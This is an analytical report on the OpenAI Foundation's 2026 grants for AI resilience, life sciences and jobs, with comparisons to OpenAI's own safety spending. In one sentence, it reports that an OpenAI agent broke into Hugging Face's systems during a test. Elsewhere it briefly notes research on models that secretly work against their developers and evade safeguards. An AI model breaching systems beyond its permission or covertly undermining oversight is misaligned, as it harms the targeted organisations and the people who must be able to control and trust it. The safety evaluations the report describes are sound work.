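The case for building a team first is that the foundation has few staff. In late summer 2026, months after its first hires, it still called its team "small" and was recruiting for more than 20 roles. These included a head of grant operations, who would set up the systems for making grants on this scale, and a head for the Alzheimer's programme, which had already announced more than $100 million in grants.

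The foundation's pace looks fast relative to that staff. It reportedly approved $1 billion in eight months, about 24 times what it gave in all of 2025. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The foundation as a whole has approved about twice that much.

Small grants can go out quickly because each mistake costs little. The foundation went from nearly 3,000 applications to 208 grants in eight weeks, and those grants averaged about $195,000. At that size, it would need more than 5,000 grants to spend $1 billion. To spend faster, it has to make larger grants or rely on intermediaries, and it did both with the Common Health Coalition. The argument for experienced staff gets stronger as grants get bigger, because a mistake on a $100 million grant costs much more.

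How much a delay matters depends on what the money is for. A jazz archive can wait a year without much harm. Hepatitis C patients would be worse off for waiting, but the treatment would still work. Preparations for dangerous AI capabilities could come too late, so the complaint about pace is most serious for AI resilience.

AI resilience also featured little in the OpenAI Foundation's announcements in the second half of 2026. In early November, the ten latest headlines on its news page went back to June and covered health data, farming, voice technology, cities and community groups. None announced a round of AI resilience grants. Headlines are only a rough guide to spending, and the recruitment notice does mention work on detecting biological threats. But the foundation was able to approve $1 billion in eight months, so a shortage of staff doesn't explain why it publicised so little about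 the programme where, by its own forecasts, speed matters most.

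## What does the foundation fund on AI risk?

The foundation funds work on AI risk through its AI resilience programme. Zaremba explained the programme's purpose in a 2026 essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*, and said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. As of early December 2026, few of these grants are public. The largest with a known recipient is $17.2 million for SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs.

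### Why "resilience"?

Zaremba begins the argument with earlier technologies that changed whole societies. Fire burned down cities until people had fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's first power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, a national electrical code and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to use a light switch.

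Zaremba concludes that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe." In his view, safety comes from layers of protection that many institutions build around a technology. AI needs such layers too, but it is developing over years instead of decades, so institutions have to build them while it is still changing.

This is a change of view for OpenAI. According to Zaremba, its early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He still calls alignment critical but now considers it one part of a larger problem. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*, Altman similarly wrote that no company can deal with AI's new threats on its own, and that Zaremba had many ideas for "a new kind of AI safety".

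The history supports part of this argument, since Edison's company could not have made every building in New York safe by itself. But some of the most important layers on Zaremba's list were compulsory. A building code works because it stops owners from using cheap, flammable materials. Grants can fund the research behind a code but can't enforce it.

The comparison also assumes that society can learn from its accidents, as people did when they rebuilt burned cities with better materials. Zaremba names speed as the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, yet he also warns of models that deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design, which fires and power grids don't do. If such a failure were too large to recover from, society would have no chance to rebuild with better protections.

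### From three areas to four

In March 2026, the foundation described the programme as having three areas: children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. Zaremba's essay added a fourth, cybersecurity. He considers AI's economic effects part of the same agenda, but that work is large enough that the foundation runs it as a separate programme.

The work on **young people** starts with research, because families and schools have little evidence to go on. Zaremba wants independent studies of where AI helps children's development, what risks it brings, and how it affects learning and relationships. He says the findings should shape safety standards for any AI product, which would include ChatGPT. Grantees could therefore easily produce results that the company dislikes.

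In **biosecurity**, the foundation gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, since preparing only for known threats would help little if AI let an attacker design a new one. Zaremba divides the work into prevention, detection and defence. Prevention means making it harder for attackers to get the expertise, equipment and materials they need. Defence includes protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments. Much of this would also help in a natural outbreak.

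**Model safety** deals with the AI systems themselves. Taylor listed independent testing, stronger industry standards, and foundational research that prevents safety problems or catches them early. Zaremba added public infrastructure for checking that models are safe once people are using them. He acknowledges that AI companies already spend heavily on model safety, but he thinks the problem also needs outside institutions.

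The **cybersecurity** money is meant for important organisations that can't afford strong defences. Large companies can buy AI tools to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, but organisations with fewer resources will take much longer. Zaremba also wants to prepare for new security problems that AGI might bring.

Of the four areas, only model safety is meant to change how AI systems behave, although the research on young people could also influence product design. The work on biosecurity and cybersecurity is meant to limit the damage people can do with very capable models, on the assumption that such models will exist.

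### The grants so far

Zaremba wrote that the foundation would share the $130 million in grants "publicly soon", but they still hadn't appeared in its latest headlines in early November. If the foundation has since approved them all, they would make up between a quarter and a half of the part of the $1 billion in reported approvals that its other announcements don't account for.

The SecureBio grant is public because SecureBio announced it in August 2026. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting a particular organism. Sequencing can detect anything with unusual DNA or RNA, including a pathogen engineered to look different from the known virus that a laboratory test targets, which that test will miss. SecureBio says the method already works, but getting from a sample to a result that anyone can act on takes about fourteen days.

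The grant is supposed to cut this by eleven days, to three, within a year. If infections double every three days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when about a thirteenth as many people have been infected. SecureBio will also extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities, increase its sequencing to 80 billion pairs of DNA reads a week, and hire outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

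Little of this work is new science. SecureBio expects most of the extra speed to come from better sample transport, automated laboratory work and faster data processing. Its laboratory could already handle more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because supplies were too expensive. The grant will be fairly easy to judge by whether SecureBio reaches three days by late 2027. It also closely fits Zaremba's idea of resilience, since fire departments needed hydrants and staff more than research.

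The foundation chose SecureBio through direct discussions and due diligence, unlike the open call it used for community groups. The discussions began in 2025, when Zaremba still worked for OpenAI. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, so it negotiated terms to protect that work. The grant can fund only detection and does not limit what SecureBio can publish. A separate SecureBio team with its own leadership and budget tests the models.

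The SecureBio grant alone doesn't show how the foundation divides its money among the four areas. The grant is probably part of the $130 million, in which case it accounts for about 13%. Model safety could receive most of the rest or almost none of it.

### Safety grants before the recapitalization

AI safety once took up most of the nonprofit's giving. OpenAI's 2024 tax return lists 16 grants for AI safety, worth $6.26 million, or 82% of everything the nonprofit gave that year. Fourteen of these were "Superalignment" research grants, which came to $4.93 million:

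| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
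| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

Another $1 million was for the AI Safety Fund, a joint fund set up by several AI companies and philanthropies, and $333,333 was for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The return contains no description of the research projects, only a note that the nonprofit may require a written agreement or regular reports, depending on the grant. It does list which universities received money and how much, which is more than the public knows about most of the $130 million.

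This kind of giving almost disappeared in 2025, because the People-First AI Fund accounted for all but about $500,000 of the year's grants.

The $130 million is about 20 times what the nonprofit gave for AI safety in 2024, but it is a much smaller share of giving than before. If the foundation has approved $1 billion in 2026 and $130 million of that is for AI resilience, the share is 13%. This includes work on biosecurity and young people that would not have counted as AI safety research in 2024. The share would be higher if the foundation has approved more resilience grants since the essay.

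### What the company pays for

The company also pays for work on AI risk, and news reports often call both the company and the foundation "OpenAI". The company's spending, much of it in products and services, doesn't count toward the foundation's $25 billion pledge.

| Date | Recipient | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The Alignment Project, a UK government research fund | $7.5 million |
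| August 2026 | 14 policy research projects | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits |
| September 2026 | Operators of essential services, first in the US | $1 billion commitment, including AI tools, training and technical help |
| October 2026 | A UK biosecurity laboratory | Credits and model access, as part of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic together |
| November 2026 | Four independent evaluators | Access to models, data and staff |

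The most important cash grant for alignment research on this list is $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, created the fund. OpenAI announced the grant in its own name and did not mention the foundation as the donor. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the grant brought the fund to more than £27 million ($34 million), so OpenAI supplied a little over a fifth. The institute chooses the projects, and OpenAI has no say in the selection. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

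The company said it wanted to support ideas that might not suit its own plans, including research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. That is a good reason to pay for outside research, because a company has little incentive to study approaches it doesn't expect to use. The fund covers subjects including game theory, cryptography and cognitive science.

The 14 policy projects are much smaller. They share $1 million in cash, about $71,000 each on average, and will run for six months. OpenAI chose them from more than 400 proposals, and some of them study AI safety and cross-border information sharing (The Korea Times, *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research*, 2026). *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists recipients from across the political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy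 Institute. Another recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, will work on monitoring the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, according to Scientific American. The size of its grant is not public.

The $1 billion for cybersecurity equals the foundation's whole pledge for its first year. OpenAI announced it about two months after one of its AI agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes an offer of AI tools, training and technical help. The offer overlaps with the foundation's cybersecurity area, which is also meant for important organisations with limited budgets.

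A dollar of credits in a grant is worth less than a dollar of cash. The recipient can spend credits only on the company's products, which may cost the company much less to provide than the credits' stated value. The credits may also bring the company customers. The UK government is putting £100 million into the UK biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

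Access can still be valuable to researchers when they can't buy it elsewhere. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

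Zaremba wants the foundation to support independent institutions like these. Grants could make them less dependent on fees from the companies they test, but they would still need a company's permission to see its unreleased models.

### How big are these sums?

For AI safety research, $130 million is a lot of money. The Alignment Project, which OpenAI called one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research, has about a quarter as much. The table compares the foundation's money with some of the largest public awards to independent safety organisations.

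| Recipient | Main work | Award |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities | About $17 million (2024) |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research, workshops and fellowships | Over $30 million |
| Redwood Research | Research on AI safety, including an investigation of the Hugging Face breach | $36 million |
| All AI resilience grants being finalised in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Over $130 million |

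METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* give the first two figures. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood's money came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The three awards total about $83 million, and the foundation was finalising more than one and a half times that amount in its first few months. However, the three awards are not yearly budgets, and awards of this size often last several years. The comparison would also be less impressive if only a small part of the foundation's $130 million were for model safety, since these three organisations work mainly on AI systems themselves.

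SecureBio's grant for a single biosecurity project is about as large as METR's 2024 award, the largest gift to that major evaluator. Biosecurity grants of this size are one reason a total for "AI resilience" is a poor measure of spending on AI safety research.

The $130 million is only 0.08% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, had already called the foundation's first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If just a tenth of the $25 billion pledge went to model safety, that would be $2.5 billion, more than 70 times the size of the Alignment Project.

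That money may help most if the foundation spends it soon. Stan forecasts that the next wave of philanthropy will bring $40 billion a year, but reports that this depends on two AI companies listing their shares. AI safety may receive only part of the money, but even a small fraction would give safety organisations many more donors to choose from. A grant that pays for a new team in 2026 could therefore matter more than a much larger one a few years later.

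### What resilience leaves out

The programme aims to reduce AI risk by adapting society to AI and making models safer. None of its four areas aims to reduce risk by slowing down AI development or preparing governments to do so. The OpenAI Foundation's home page describes the programme as "practical technical solutions", and campaigning for stricter laws would not fit that description well.

The best argument for the foundation's choice is that many defences work no matter who builds a dangerous model. If OpenAI stopped building models, an attacker could use another company's, and faster detection of a pandemic would help in either case. SecureBio makes this point in calling for defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards. Such defences are also public goods, which private companies have little reason to pay for. A charity with billions of dollars can therefore add a lot by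 funding them, while the company can pay for much of its own alignment research.

The critics' best argument is that resilience takes rapid AI progress for granted and pays for dealing with the consequences. The company lists AI resilience next to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. This view of safety assumes that companies will keep releasing models and that society will have to adapt. If Zaremba is right that earlier technologies took decades or longer to become safe, slowing AI down would be an obvious way to give institutions more time. He doesn't discuss that option in his essay, although he writes that cities once debated giving up electricity.

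Better defences could also weaken the pressure on AI companies to maintain safeguards. A company might point to the foundation's biosecurity grants when critics ask why its models can explain dangerous biology, or it might take more risks because it thinks society is better protected. This worry is reasonable but shouldn't count for much against the SecureBio grant. Even with a three-day warning, people would still have to find, produce and distribute a treatment, so no responsible developer could treat the warning as a replacement for safeguards. Legal liability and bad publicity also give companies reasons to keep them.

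The foundation's dependence on OpenAI's share price is a more serious problem, because a law that slowed AI development could cost the foundation billions of dollars. Funding pandemic detection carries no such risk, and cybersecurity grants might even create customers for OpenAI. This doesn't prove that money influenced the choice of areas, since many people with no stake in OpenAI also support this work. But it does mean the foundation is unlikely to correct a bias toward work that doesn't threaten OpenAI's share price on its own.

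Other donors do pay for political work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that the AI safety field has built real capacity but lacks the political and organisational strength to protect and use it. It recommends giving $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that wants to defend the UK's position on AI safety through polling and press work. Zaremba, by contrast, sees a shortage of technical defences and independent institutions.

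US law would allow the foundation to do some of this as well. Public charities may lobby within limits, and the 2024 return shows that the nonprofit could have spent up to $538,765 on lobbying that year but reported spending nothing. The limit rises to $1 million for charities with large budgets, and neutral policy research generally doesn't count toward it. The foundation could therefore spend far more than $1 million studying, for example, how governments might verify an agreement to limit AI training.

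Some of the model safety work could help slow AI development, even if the foundation doesn't intend it to. Independent tests can show that a model is too dangerous to release, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Public infrastructure for checking deployed models could also help regulators enforce limits. The programme's usefulness to people who want a slower pace will depend on whether grantees may publish such findings and recommend that a company stop, both of which SecureBio's terms allow.

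## What does it fund in the life sciences?

The foundation's life sciences programme mostly pays scientists to run experiments and publish data that AI systems can learn from. Jacob Trefethen, who leads it, has launched two strands so far. AI for Alzheimer's began in April 2026 with more than $100 million in grants, and Public Data for Health followed in September with more than $125 million. Together they make up more than a fifth of the $1 billion that the foundation has reportedly approved. The foundation has not yet announced any grants for a third strand, on diseases that kill or disable very large numbers of people.

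### Why pay for data?

Mahajan and Trefethen argue that an AI system can find and check a mathematical proof without any new information about the world, but someone has to test a theory about a disease in cells, animals or people. AI can find patterns in existing biological data that people have missed, but it can't reliably fill in what nobody has measured. They therefore expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to come from combining better models with new observations.

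They also argue that the market supplies too little of this data. A company that pays for a dataset and publishes it bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. A university laboratory may want the data but lack the money or staff to collect it on a large scale.

### AI for Alzheimer's

Trefethen chose Alzheimer's partly because medicine has made little progress against it. Over the last few decades, death rates at any given age have fallen for heart disease, infectious disease and some cancers, but not for neurodegenerative diseases. He also thinks AI is well suited to studying Alzheimer's. The disease seems to have many interacting causes, including genes, misfolded proteins and inflammation, and AI can analyse symptoms, biological measurements and drug tests together.

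Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all either didn't work or had unwanted side effects. Arc Institute's *Arc's Alzheimer's Disease Initiative* estimates that governments and drug companies have spent over $100 billion on research. The foundation's first grants are about a thousandth of that, so they will have to support something the earlier work missed.

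The plan starts by mapping the disease's causes. Arc, a nonprofit research institute, builds small three-dimensional models of human brain tissue, some of which include the brain's immune cells. Its researchers use patient data to decide how to disturb the tissue's genes, immune signals or metabolism, then measure how the cells change. They use the results to improve an AI model, which helps them choose the next experiments. If many combinations of risk factors disrupt the same process, that process is a promising drug target, because a drug aimed at it might help patients whose disease began in different ways.

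The next step is to make a drug that acts on the target. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, led by Nobel laureate David Baker, uses AI to design proteins that attach to, change or break down molecules involved in Alzheimer's. Neurologists and neuroscientists at the hospital group Mass General Brigham are collaborating on this step. Trefethen expects AI to raise the success rate of new drugs, but he says researchers will have to test the designs in cells, tissues and animals to find out whether it does.

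EvE Bio, a nonprofit, tests compounds against many biological targets and releases the resulting drug activity data openly. Trefethen also wants to extend existing studies that follow patients over time, and to persuade biotech companies to make some of their data open.

The University of California, San Francisco, is working on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease such as proteins in the blood. Alzheimer's develops slowly, so a trial that waits for memory loss can take years. A biomarker that changes earlier could show sooner whether a drug is working, if improving the biomarker also helps the patient. Researchers can also add a biomarker measurement to a trial for another condition, as they did in a recent cardiovascular trial that Trefethen cites.

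The last part of the plan could reach patients fastest because it uses treatments that already exist. Trefethen's examples are lithium orotate and an off-patent shingles vaccine. Both have some supporting evidence, but companies have little reason to pay for a trial when they can't charge a high price for the treatment. In mice, lithium orotate reversed signs of the disease and restored memory. Bruce Yankner of Harvard Medical School, whom Trefethen quotes, only hopes that this will carry over to people.

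It is too early to judge any of this by its effect on patients. Even a good drug target from Arc would still need years of laboratory work and trials. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), no fully AI-designed drug had passed a phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, as of April 2026. Trefethen acknowledges that some experiments will fail. He says that external scientists reviewed the strategy but doesn't name them. The scientists he quotes in support mostly work at the institutions he lists as collaborators, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the plan is good.

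### Public Data for Health

Public Data for Health covers many diseases. Mahajan and Trefethen look for datasets that are "connected", "scarce" or "direct", and expect most of those they fund to have one or two of these properties. Connected data follow biology across several steps, while most existing datasets capture only one step.

The University of North Carolina's (UNC) project is a good example of connected and direct data. UNC will receive $40 million, or up to a third of the first $125 million, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). It is studying personalised cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to attack proteins on that patient's tumour. To design one, researchers usually sequence the tumour's genes and predict which abnormal proteins will appear on the surface of its cells. They often don't check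 the prediction, because measuring the surface directly is difficult and expensive. They also rarely measure how strongly the patient's immune system reacts to each protein.

UNC will measure both across hundreds of tumours from several types of cancer, then publish the data without patients' identities. AI developers could use the data to train models that choose better vaccine targets. The grant also funds clinical trials at UNC that will compare several vaccine formulations in triple-negative breast cancer.

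CTD Commons will try to obtain records of failed drugs. A Common Technical Document, or CTD, is the file a company assembles on an experimental drug. It includes animal safety tests, manufacturing details and letters to and from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. When a drug fails, companies publish only a small part of this file, so another company may repeat the same mistake. The main risk is that owners will refuse to sell or donate their files. Mahajan and Trefethen describe the project as a test of whether anyone can acquire them.

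### How OpenADMET tests predictions

Another grantee, OpenADMET, collects data on what the body does to a drug. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. A molecule may work well against a disease in a dish but fail as a medicine because it never leaves the gut, breaks down too quickly or poisons the liver.

One of its competitions used data that Expansion Therapeutics, a biotech company, had collected while developing drugs for conditions including dementia. The data covered more than 7,000 molecules. OpenADMET's *Advancing Predictive ADMET Modeling Through Community-Driven Science* (2025) lists nine laboratory measurements, which answer four practical questions:

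| Question | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Will it dissolve and still cross membranes? | Solubility; preference for fat over water |
| Can it get through the gut wall? | Speed of crossing a layer of intestinal-type cells; difference between the two directions |
| How quickly will the liver break it down? | Breakdown by human liver material; breakdown by mouse liver material |
| How much is free to act? | Share not bound to proteins in mouse blood plasma, brain and muscle |

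The organisers gave competitors the structures and measurements of some molecules, but only the structures of the rest. Each team trained a model on the first group and used it to predict the measurements for the second. The organisers scored the predictions by their average error against the real measurements. The second group came from later in the same drug projects, which made the task similar to a chemist's job of predicting how the next design will behave.

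The answers have to be hidden because a model can score well on a public test if its training data included the answers or its developers adjusted it to do well on that particular test. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* checks leading ADMET models on a public leaderboard for these problems. A blinded test largely prevents them, although developers can still overfit if they see partial scores during the competition. The drug company Merck limited this risk by submitting fewer than 20 models, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026).

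The results support the foundation's emphasis on data, but they also show that more data isn't always better. Merck, which came second out of more than 370 teams, added about 700,000 of its own compounds to the training data. This improved its predictions of solubility but worsened its predictions of fat preference, probably because Merck had measured that property by a different method. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* describes the same problem in databases, which often combine results from laboratories that used different test conditions. New data measured consistently could therefore be worth more than a much larger collection from many sources.

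Training on molecules without measurements is not a full substitute either. Wijaya and Babaei tested three models already trained on millions of molecular structures in *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*. With 10 to 1,000 measured examples from OpenADMET, the models' ready-made descriptions of molecules gave worse predictions than a much simpler, older way of describing chemical structure, and the gap grew with more examples. The paper offers a statistical correction but calls it only a partial remedy.

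The most recent competition covered enzymes that break down most small-molecule drugs. If one drug blocks these enzymes, another can build up to dangerous levels in the body. Competitors had to predict how strongly 750 compounds would block four of the enzymes, on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in concentration. An error of half a unit is therefore an error of about threefold. Inductive (2026), a drug-discovery company, announced in November that it had beaten more than 270 other participants. It has won all four OpenADMET competitions with models that use a private pool of data from drug companies.

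Inductive's record offers a useful test of the foundation's grant. If open data becomes good enough, a team that uses only public data should be able to match Inductive. An earlier competition makes this plausible. *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* reports that its team used only public data and finished second of 39, behind a model with private data.

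Better scores matter only if they lead to better drugs. The next sign of success would be that chemists make and test fewer molecules before they find a good one. For this, a model mainly has to rank molecules correctly, even if its predicted values are off.

The final aim is for fewer drugs to fail in trials. Mahajan and Trefethen put the failure rate at 90%, and *An End-User Audit* attributes up to half of failures to ADMET problems. On those figures, up to 45 of every 100 drugs fail because of ADMET. If a perfect model kept those 45 out of trials, 10 of the remaining 55 would succeed, raising the success rate from 10% to about 18%, or higher if chemists could fix some of the bad molecules instead of dropping them. Most drugs would still fail for other reasons, such as not working against the disease.

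The first three competitions ended before the foundation announced its grant. They are evidence that the method works, but not of what the foundation's money has added.

### High-burden diseases

The third strand is much less developed. Taylor said in March 2026 that it would start with a workshop for AI researchers and disease experts. In late summer the foundation was still looking for a programme director to help build the work "from the ground up". The job notice, OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases*, defines a high-burden disease as one that each year causes more than 500,000 deaths or 25 million disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The disease must also receive too little research money because of a market failure. The notice lists tuberculosis, newborn mortality, stroke and hepatitis B as possible examples.

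This definition justifies charity better than the choice of Alzheimer's does. A company with an effective Alzheimer's drug could sell it to millions of people in rich countries, while many tuberculosis patients can't pay much for a new medicine. The foundation had other reasons to begin with Alzheimer's, since the disease as a whole doesn't lack commercial interest. The foundation's argument about market failure applies better to particular projects, such as trials of off-patent treatments.

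The strand is also limited to research and development, although many people die of diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. Bill Gates said in January 2026 that using AI to deliver care was "even more important" than using it for drug discovery (Observer, *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program*, 2026). The Gates Foundation and OpenAI were starting a $50 million programme for 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa, or about $50,000 per clinic. At that rate, the money for Alzheimer's could have supported 2,000 clinics. The OpenAI Foundation does fund the delivery of care elsewhere, most clearly through its hepatitis C grant, but that grant helps patients in four US states.

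### Does health research fit a mission about AGI?

The foundation's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Taylor divides this into two jobs, helping people use AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for AI's dangers. Medical research belongs to the first. Trefethen adds that Alzheimer's is a good test of what AI can do for health because other methods have achieved so little against it.

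This reading of the mission is reasonable but very broad, since almost any good use of AI would qualify. Some of the work hardly depends on AI. A shingles vaccine trial, for example, would be just as valuable if the researchers analysed it with ordinary statistics. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* welcomed the grants largely because they pay human researchers, and saw them as a useful correction to the idea that AI will simply cure all diseases.

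A more specific argument is that data collected now would let AGI start work earlier. If AGI arrives soon, it may be able to read all the research on a disease and propose treatments within days, but cells will still take time to grow and researchers will still have to follow patients for years. This is a strong reason to fund slow experiments and long patient studies, but a weaker one to fund drug design, which a better AI system might soon do more cheaply. The argument could also fail for some datasets, because a more capable system might choose different experiments and make today's measurements less useful.

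The foundation's announced life sciences grants total at least $225 million, compared with the $130 million it was finalising for AI resilience. Curing Alzheimer's would be a great benefit of AI, but it would do little to prevent a disaster caused by AI. People who think such a disaster is likely therefore have good reason to think the current balance is wrong, even if every health grant succeeds.

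### Who gains from open data?

Researchers without money for their own experiments probably gain the most, but AI companies gain too. OpenAI, which sells to this market, launched a life sciences model in April 2026, at first for selected business customers. It now offers GPT-Rosalind with a workspace for researchers, as described in its *Rosalind*.

OpenADMET's data could help OpenAI with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6 Astra was better at explaining experimental evidence than at selecting compounds or predicting their numerical properties, many of which OpenADMET measures. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit on MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug chemistry problems that OpenAI published in November 2026.

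Competitors can use the same data, though. The chip maker NVIDIA came third in the latest competition, and Recursion, a company that uses AI to find drugs, came fourth. *Mol-JEPA* (2026) tests an AI model for molecules on several OpenADMET datasets. OpenAI therefore benefits from open publication, but so do others. The arrangement would be much more worrying if OpenAI received data early or chose which properties to measure.

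Releasing data openly carries a different risk when the data could help someone make a weapon. Axios reports that over 100 scientists from several countries want stricter rules for training AI on sensitive biological data. Data on tumours and failed drugs is unlikely to help someone design a pathogen. Toxicity data needs more care, because a model that can recognise poisonous molecules could also help someone look for them. The foundation's biosecurity staff would be well placed to review such datasets before release.

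### Would other funders have paid?

Other funders were already supporting some of this work. OpenADMET's first money came from ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research (OpenADMET, 2025). The Gates Foundation, the software company Schrödinger and the Astera Institute later funded more of its work. In July, Inductive, then called Inductive Bio, announced that ARPA-H had also chosen it to lead a project worth up to $21 million on predicting liver and heart damage (Inductive Bio, 2026).

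Alzheimer's research has other funders. In April 2026, the US National Institutes of Health gave $12.5 million to the next phase of a project that uses AI to classify Alzheimer's and find drug targets, bringing its total support to $30.7 million (Sheehan, 2026, *NIH investment totaling 30.7M will expand USC-led AI effort*). The Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative doubled a $1 million prize for AI tools that help researchers study the disease. Arc Institute announced in 2025 that its AI models of cells had won support from The Audacious Project, a group of donors.

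The foundation's money has therefore probably made several of these projects bigger or faster, though some version of them would have gone ahead anyway. The size of the grants can still matter. If the six institutions share the $100 million for Alzheimer's research equally, each will get about $17 million, which is more than the new NIH grant. UNC's $40 million is more than the $36 million that Google's charitable arm recently divided among 17 health and climate projects (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). Few funders would give that much to a single cancer dataset and its related trials.

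The foundation has probably made the most difference by funding work that nobody can earn much from, even if it succeeds. CTD Commons is the clearest case, because the companies that own the records gain little by releasing them and the companies that need them can't see what they contain. Trials of off-patent drugs are another. Both could easily fail, but a failure would cost the foundation very little relative to its wealth, and doctors would still learn from a negative trial result which treatment not to use.

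## What does it fund on jobs and the economy?

The foundation has pledged an initial $250 million for Economic Futures, a programme it announced on 27 May 2026. The programme covers AI's effects on work, support for people who lose their jobs, and new ways to share the money AI makes. Little of the spending is visible yet. The one large jobs project the foundation has publicly joined is RAISE US, a national workforce nonprofit that started in June, and the size of the foundation's contribution is not public.

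### What the money is for

The plan starts with measurement. Siddarth and Zaremba argue that ordinary statistics could miss who gains from AI, since the value may go to workers, customers, governments or the owners of capital. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and workers receive 60 of them. If AI raises output to 120 but workers' share falls to 50%, GDP grows by a fifth while total wages stay at 60.

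Many studies of AI and jobs examine which tasks AI could do. That alone can't show what will happen to employment, because a firm that automates half of someone's tasks might dismiss that person, give them other work, or cut its prices and hire more people to meet demand. Siddarth and Zaremba therefore want better public data on wages, job changes and firms' behaviour, including in poorer countries, where such data is scarce.

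For people who lose work, they list easier access to unemployment insurance, help finding a new occupation, and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. They acknowledge that the evidence for traditional retraining is mixed. They also want to give workers a say in how employers use AI.

The foundation can't pay for much of this support itself. At $10,000 per person, the whole $250 million would help 25,000 people. The money would be better spent testing policies that governments could then pay for. Siddarth and Zaremba plan to fund pilots and help public institutions run such programmes.

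They also want to prepare for a future in which wages make up a much smaller share of income. Their ideas include higher taxes on capital, taxes on unusually large profits, and public investment funds like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. Tax rates could rise automatically if workers' share of income fell.

Some of these ideas would cost the foundation money. If OpenAI had to pay a $10 billion windfall tax, the foundation's 26% stake means it would bear about $2.6 billion, ten times the programme's budget. The foundation deserves credit for listing such taxes, but a better test will be whether it funds a detailed design of one that OpenAI would owe.

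In March 2026 Taylor presented jobs and AI resilience as separate areas, but the foundation's later job postings list "the future of the economy" as part of AI resilience. If the economic work counts as resilience work, the $250 million could be part of the $25 billion pledge rather than additional money.

### The foundation's own economics lab

According to NDTV, the foundation is willing to fund organisations that aren't nonprofits. It will also do some of the work itself. *Head of Econ Lab*, an OpenAI Foundation job notice with a salary of $300,000 to $600,000, describes a small team that would study what happens to an economy when AI can do most valuable work as well as people can. The head of the lab would decide whether each project needs an employee, a grant, a fellowship or a commissioned study. One suggested hire is a specialist in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could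 slowly lose influence over the economy and government as AI replaces their labour.

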